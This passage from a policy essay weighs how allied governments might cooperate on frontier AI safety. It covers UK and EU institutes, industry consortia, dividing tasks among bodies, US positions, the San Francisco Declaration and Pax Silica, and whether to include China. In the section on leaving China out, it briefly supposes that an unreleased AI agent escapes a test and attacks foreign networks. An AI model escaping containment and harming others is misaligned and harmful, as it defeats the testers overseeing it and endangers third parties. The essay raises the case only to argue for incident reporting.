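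The main problem is that the EU's powers apply mostly to models that a company puts on the European market, so they are weakest before release, when testing is most useful. Companies might also tell UK AISI less if its staff could help the EU fine them. Britain has often sided with the United States on AI. For example, both refused to sign the declaration that the EU supported at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

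### A body run by developers

Developers already have the models, the logs and most of the engineers. Their Frontier Model Forum lets members warn each other. RAND outlined four options in a separate report on AI security. One is a stronger version of the Forum, an industry consortium that would certify companies that follow its security rules. The other three are government-enforced standards, a programme that authorises developers for federal use, and self-regulation with closer government help.

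A certificate from an industry body means little unless losing it has serious consequences. American nuclear operators take reviews by their industry's own institute seriously partly because the results affect their insurance premiums and a federal regulator can shut down a plant. Governments could create similar pressure by buying AI only from certified developers.

Competition law is another obstacle. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argue that a proposed bill would help keep competition law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Sharing technical details of an attack carries little legal risk, but if five rivals agreed to delay a dangerous kind of model, a court might treat them as a cartel restricting supply. Developers are therefore likely to be most nervous about the agreements that matter most for safety.

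### Which tasks need a single body

Every arrangement lacks something, so allies could divide the work among several. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, recommends three overlapping circles of international cooperation. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026), an Atlantic Council paper, calls for shared public institutions as well as coalitions and compatible standards. How far allies should divide the work depends on whether duplication helps or hurts.

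| Task | How many bodies? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Several | Separate tests are less likely to share a mistake |
| Paying for research | Several | Different funders back different ideas |
| Enforcing laws | Several | Each authority can enforce only its own law |
| Maintaining definitions and the incident form | One | Reports on different forms are hard to compare |
| Keeping the list of emergency contacts | One | A duty officer needs a single up-to-date list |
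| Leading an investigation | One for each incident | Competing requests for the same records waste time |

The OECD could maintain the form, and Britain, as the Network's coordinator, could keep the contact list and call every number on it once a month. Neither job requires a treaty or access to models.

Dividing the work creates a risk that no institution sees all the evidence. Suppose UK AISI finds an odd behaviour in a test, Australia reports an attack to the OECD and a Japanese cyber agency issues a warning. All three might concern the same fault. A shared reference number for each incident would make the connection easier to spot. Software security has used such numbers since 1999 so that defenders can tell when they are discussing the same flaw.

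That system also shows the danger of relying on one body. An American non-profit runs it with US government money, and in April 2025 the contract came within a day of lapsing. Several countries should fund any single AI registry, and there should be a copy outside the United States.

### What the governments want

American officials have a coherent reason to resist most of these designs. In their view, a body that could delay a release would risk the American lead, while other countries would lose little. At the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said that the United States must "ensure American-led systems are the global default". President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

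This position rules out an allied regulator, but not joint tests or shared security. The June executive order also provides for "trusted partners" that can see frontier models early. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* calls for published criteria for choosing these partners. If the government adopted such criteria and let foreign institutes apply, allies would at least know how to qualify.

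Many Europeans think the United States treats them as customers. Calcara and Meyers write that the second Trump administration sees allies mainly as "export destinations", although they also fault the Biden administration for consulting Europe too little. Recent events have strengthened this view. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) says the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June. A European hospital that had built its software on one of them could do nothing about the outage. *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni 2026), a RAND report, calls European scepticism about dependence on the United States a legitimate response to an unequal relationship.

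Calcara and Meyers blame the EU as well as Washington. EU countries disagree about how to treat China, which makes the EU a difficult partner on security. They think a grand transatlantic agreement on AI is unachievable for now, and suggest regular talks, joint planning for possible crises, and cooperation on older types of chip, where the two sides' interests are closer. Later, a "club" of the EU, the United States and similar democracies could coordinate industrial and security policy.

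The smaller steps are sensible, but it is unclear how they would lead to a club. Years of cooperation on older chips might build some goodwill, but no one would learn how to test a frontier model from it. A club would also require Washington to let its allies influence decisions that, according to the paper, two administrations have made largely alone.

Some middle powers, meaning countries with real influence but no hope of matching the United States or China, have begun to cooperate among themselves. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to share information on new capabilities and risks, exchange research and develop testing methods. They also expect to exchange staff, according to Hunton's *UK and Australia Announce Memorandum of Understanding on AI Security* (2026). RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* proposes a British-Canadian partnership that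 like-minded countries in Europe and Asia could join later, though it is mainly about putting AI to use. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues in *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) that earlier cyber crises showed such countries are stronger when they work together, and in *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) that Britain should help organise them.

These countries can pool testers, money and incident reports without American permission. They can do less to help each other get access to American models before release. Still, a developer might find a joint request from Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia harder to ignore than four separate ones, particularly if the four governments offered to accept one set of tests.

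### The November agreement on AI supply chains

The United States brought several allies together in November 2026, but the subject was supply chains. The State Department lists ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration is often described as an agreement of nine governments, following a Financial Times report that EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) relays.

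The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative that began in December 2025 and aims to make AI supply chains less dependent on China. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories want to protect "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure". The technologies include software, materials, components and know-how whose theft could give a hostile country a military or economic advantage. The infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms. The governments also proposed five working groups, on policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in industry, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. The declaration calls the hubs "safe harbours", but the term does not refer here to legal protection for companies that report incidents.

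The signatories took on no treaty obligations, tariffs or trade bans, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), adds that they have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export rules. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much had been spent.

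More importantly for AI safety, the State Department's account of the declaration includes no commitment to test models, give allies access to them or report incidents. The working group on security and resilience comes closest to covering these tasks. A model's weights seem to fit the definition of a sensitive technology, so the group could agree on how testers should protect an unreleased model from theft. That would answer one of Washington's more reasonable objections to sharing models.

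Membership is a further difficulty. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, notes criticism that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. The EU was outside Pax Silica in April, when Calcara and Meyers wrote, but The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists it as a member in June. The EU was due to sign the San Francisco Declaration soon after the first ten signatories, along with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. Some EU countries worried, however, that the American rules were too broad and might limit their freedom to regulate.

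Nine governments signed the Paris Declaration, which does deal with evaluations and incidents, six days before the San Francisco signing. Only Britain and Japan were original signatories of both. They could usefully propose common security rules for testers in both groups, so that a laboratory in Paris or Ottawa would have to meet the same standard as one in Canberra.

### Leaving China out

An allies-only body has an advantage when members handle unreleased models or lists of unfixed flaws. No American administration is likely to share those with China, and the allies would probably share less with each other if China were a member. Excluding China also does little to hinder testing of Chinese models that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3, which the American and British institutes have examined.

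Excluding China would do more harm in incident reporting. If a Chinese developer's unreleased agent escaped a test and began attacking foreign networks, allied governments would want to hear about it from China within hours, but an allies-only body would have no right to ask China for that information. Exclusion also gives China a reason to dismiss any rules the allies write. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), by the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle", and the Chinese foreign ministry used similar language.

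The United States has dealt with part of this problem separately, announcing a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Cooperating with allies hasn't prevented talks with China. Days after the San Francisco signing, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", though he gave no details.

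Rivals have cooperated on narrow safety problems before. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together during the Cold War on how to check nuclear tests. That work helped later arms control agreements. An incident line requires even less technical trust, since each side can decide what to tell the other.

That freedom is also the line's weakness, because the line works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Nobody has shown publicly that the line has carried a real AI warning. If China told the United States about a dangerous agent, Japan and Britain would depend on American officials to pass the message on, perhaps while those officials were still deciding what it meant.

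Trust and inclusion therefore conflict less than they seem to, as long as no single body tries to do everything. Allies can share models and details of unfixed flaws only with each other and still exchange emergency contact numbers with China. The United States could agree now to forward any urgent Chinese warning to its allies within a fixed number of hours, or other governments could ask China for their own hotlines.

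### What could change in 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* says this makes strong AI legislation much more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it, unless two-thirds of both houses overrode his veto. The most useful law for allies might be one that gives US CAISI a permanent legal basis and a larger budget, and instructs it to share results with named partners. A future White House would then find it harder to redirect the center or cut an ally off informally.

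Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president, and *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that it will. A committee could ask who decided to keep new models from UK AISI and why, and the answers would help Britain judge how likely this is to happen again. But more attention from Congress could make the administration more protective of American models, and Democrats may care more about jobs and electricity bills than about testing by allies.

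Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain could use the role to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the support of both the United States and China. G20 leaders decide by consensus, so a detailed safety framework would be hard to agree on. It would be much easier to agree that every member will name an emergency contact for AI incidents, which would extend the idea of the US-China line to countries such as India and Brazil.

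The presidency could also complicate Britain's relations with Washington. British ministers would be seeking China's agreement to shared rules while asking American officials to trust UK AISI with unreleased models. They could reduce the tension by keeping the institute's secret work out of the G20 talks and raising it in the G7, which the United States chairs the same year.
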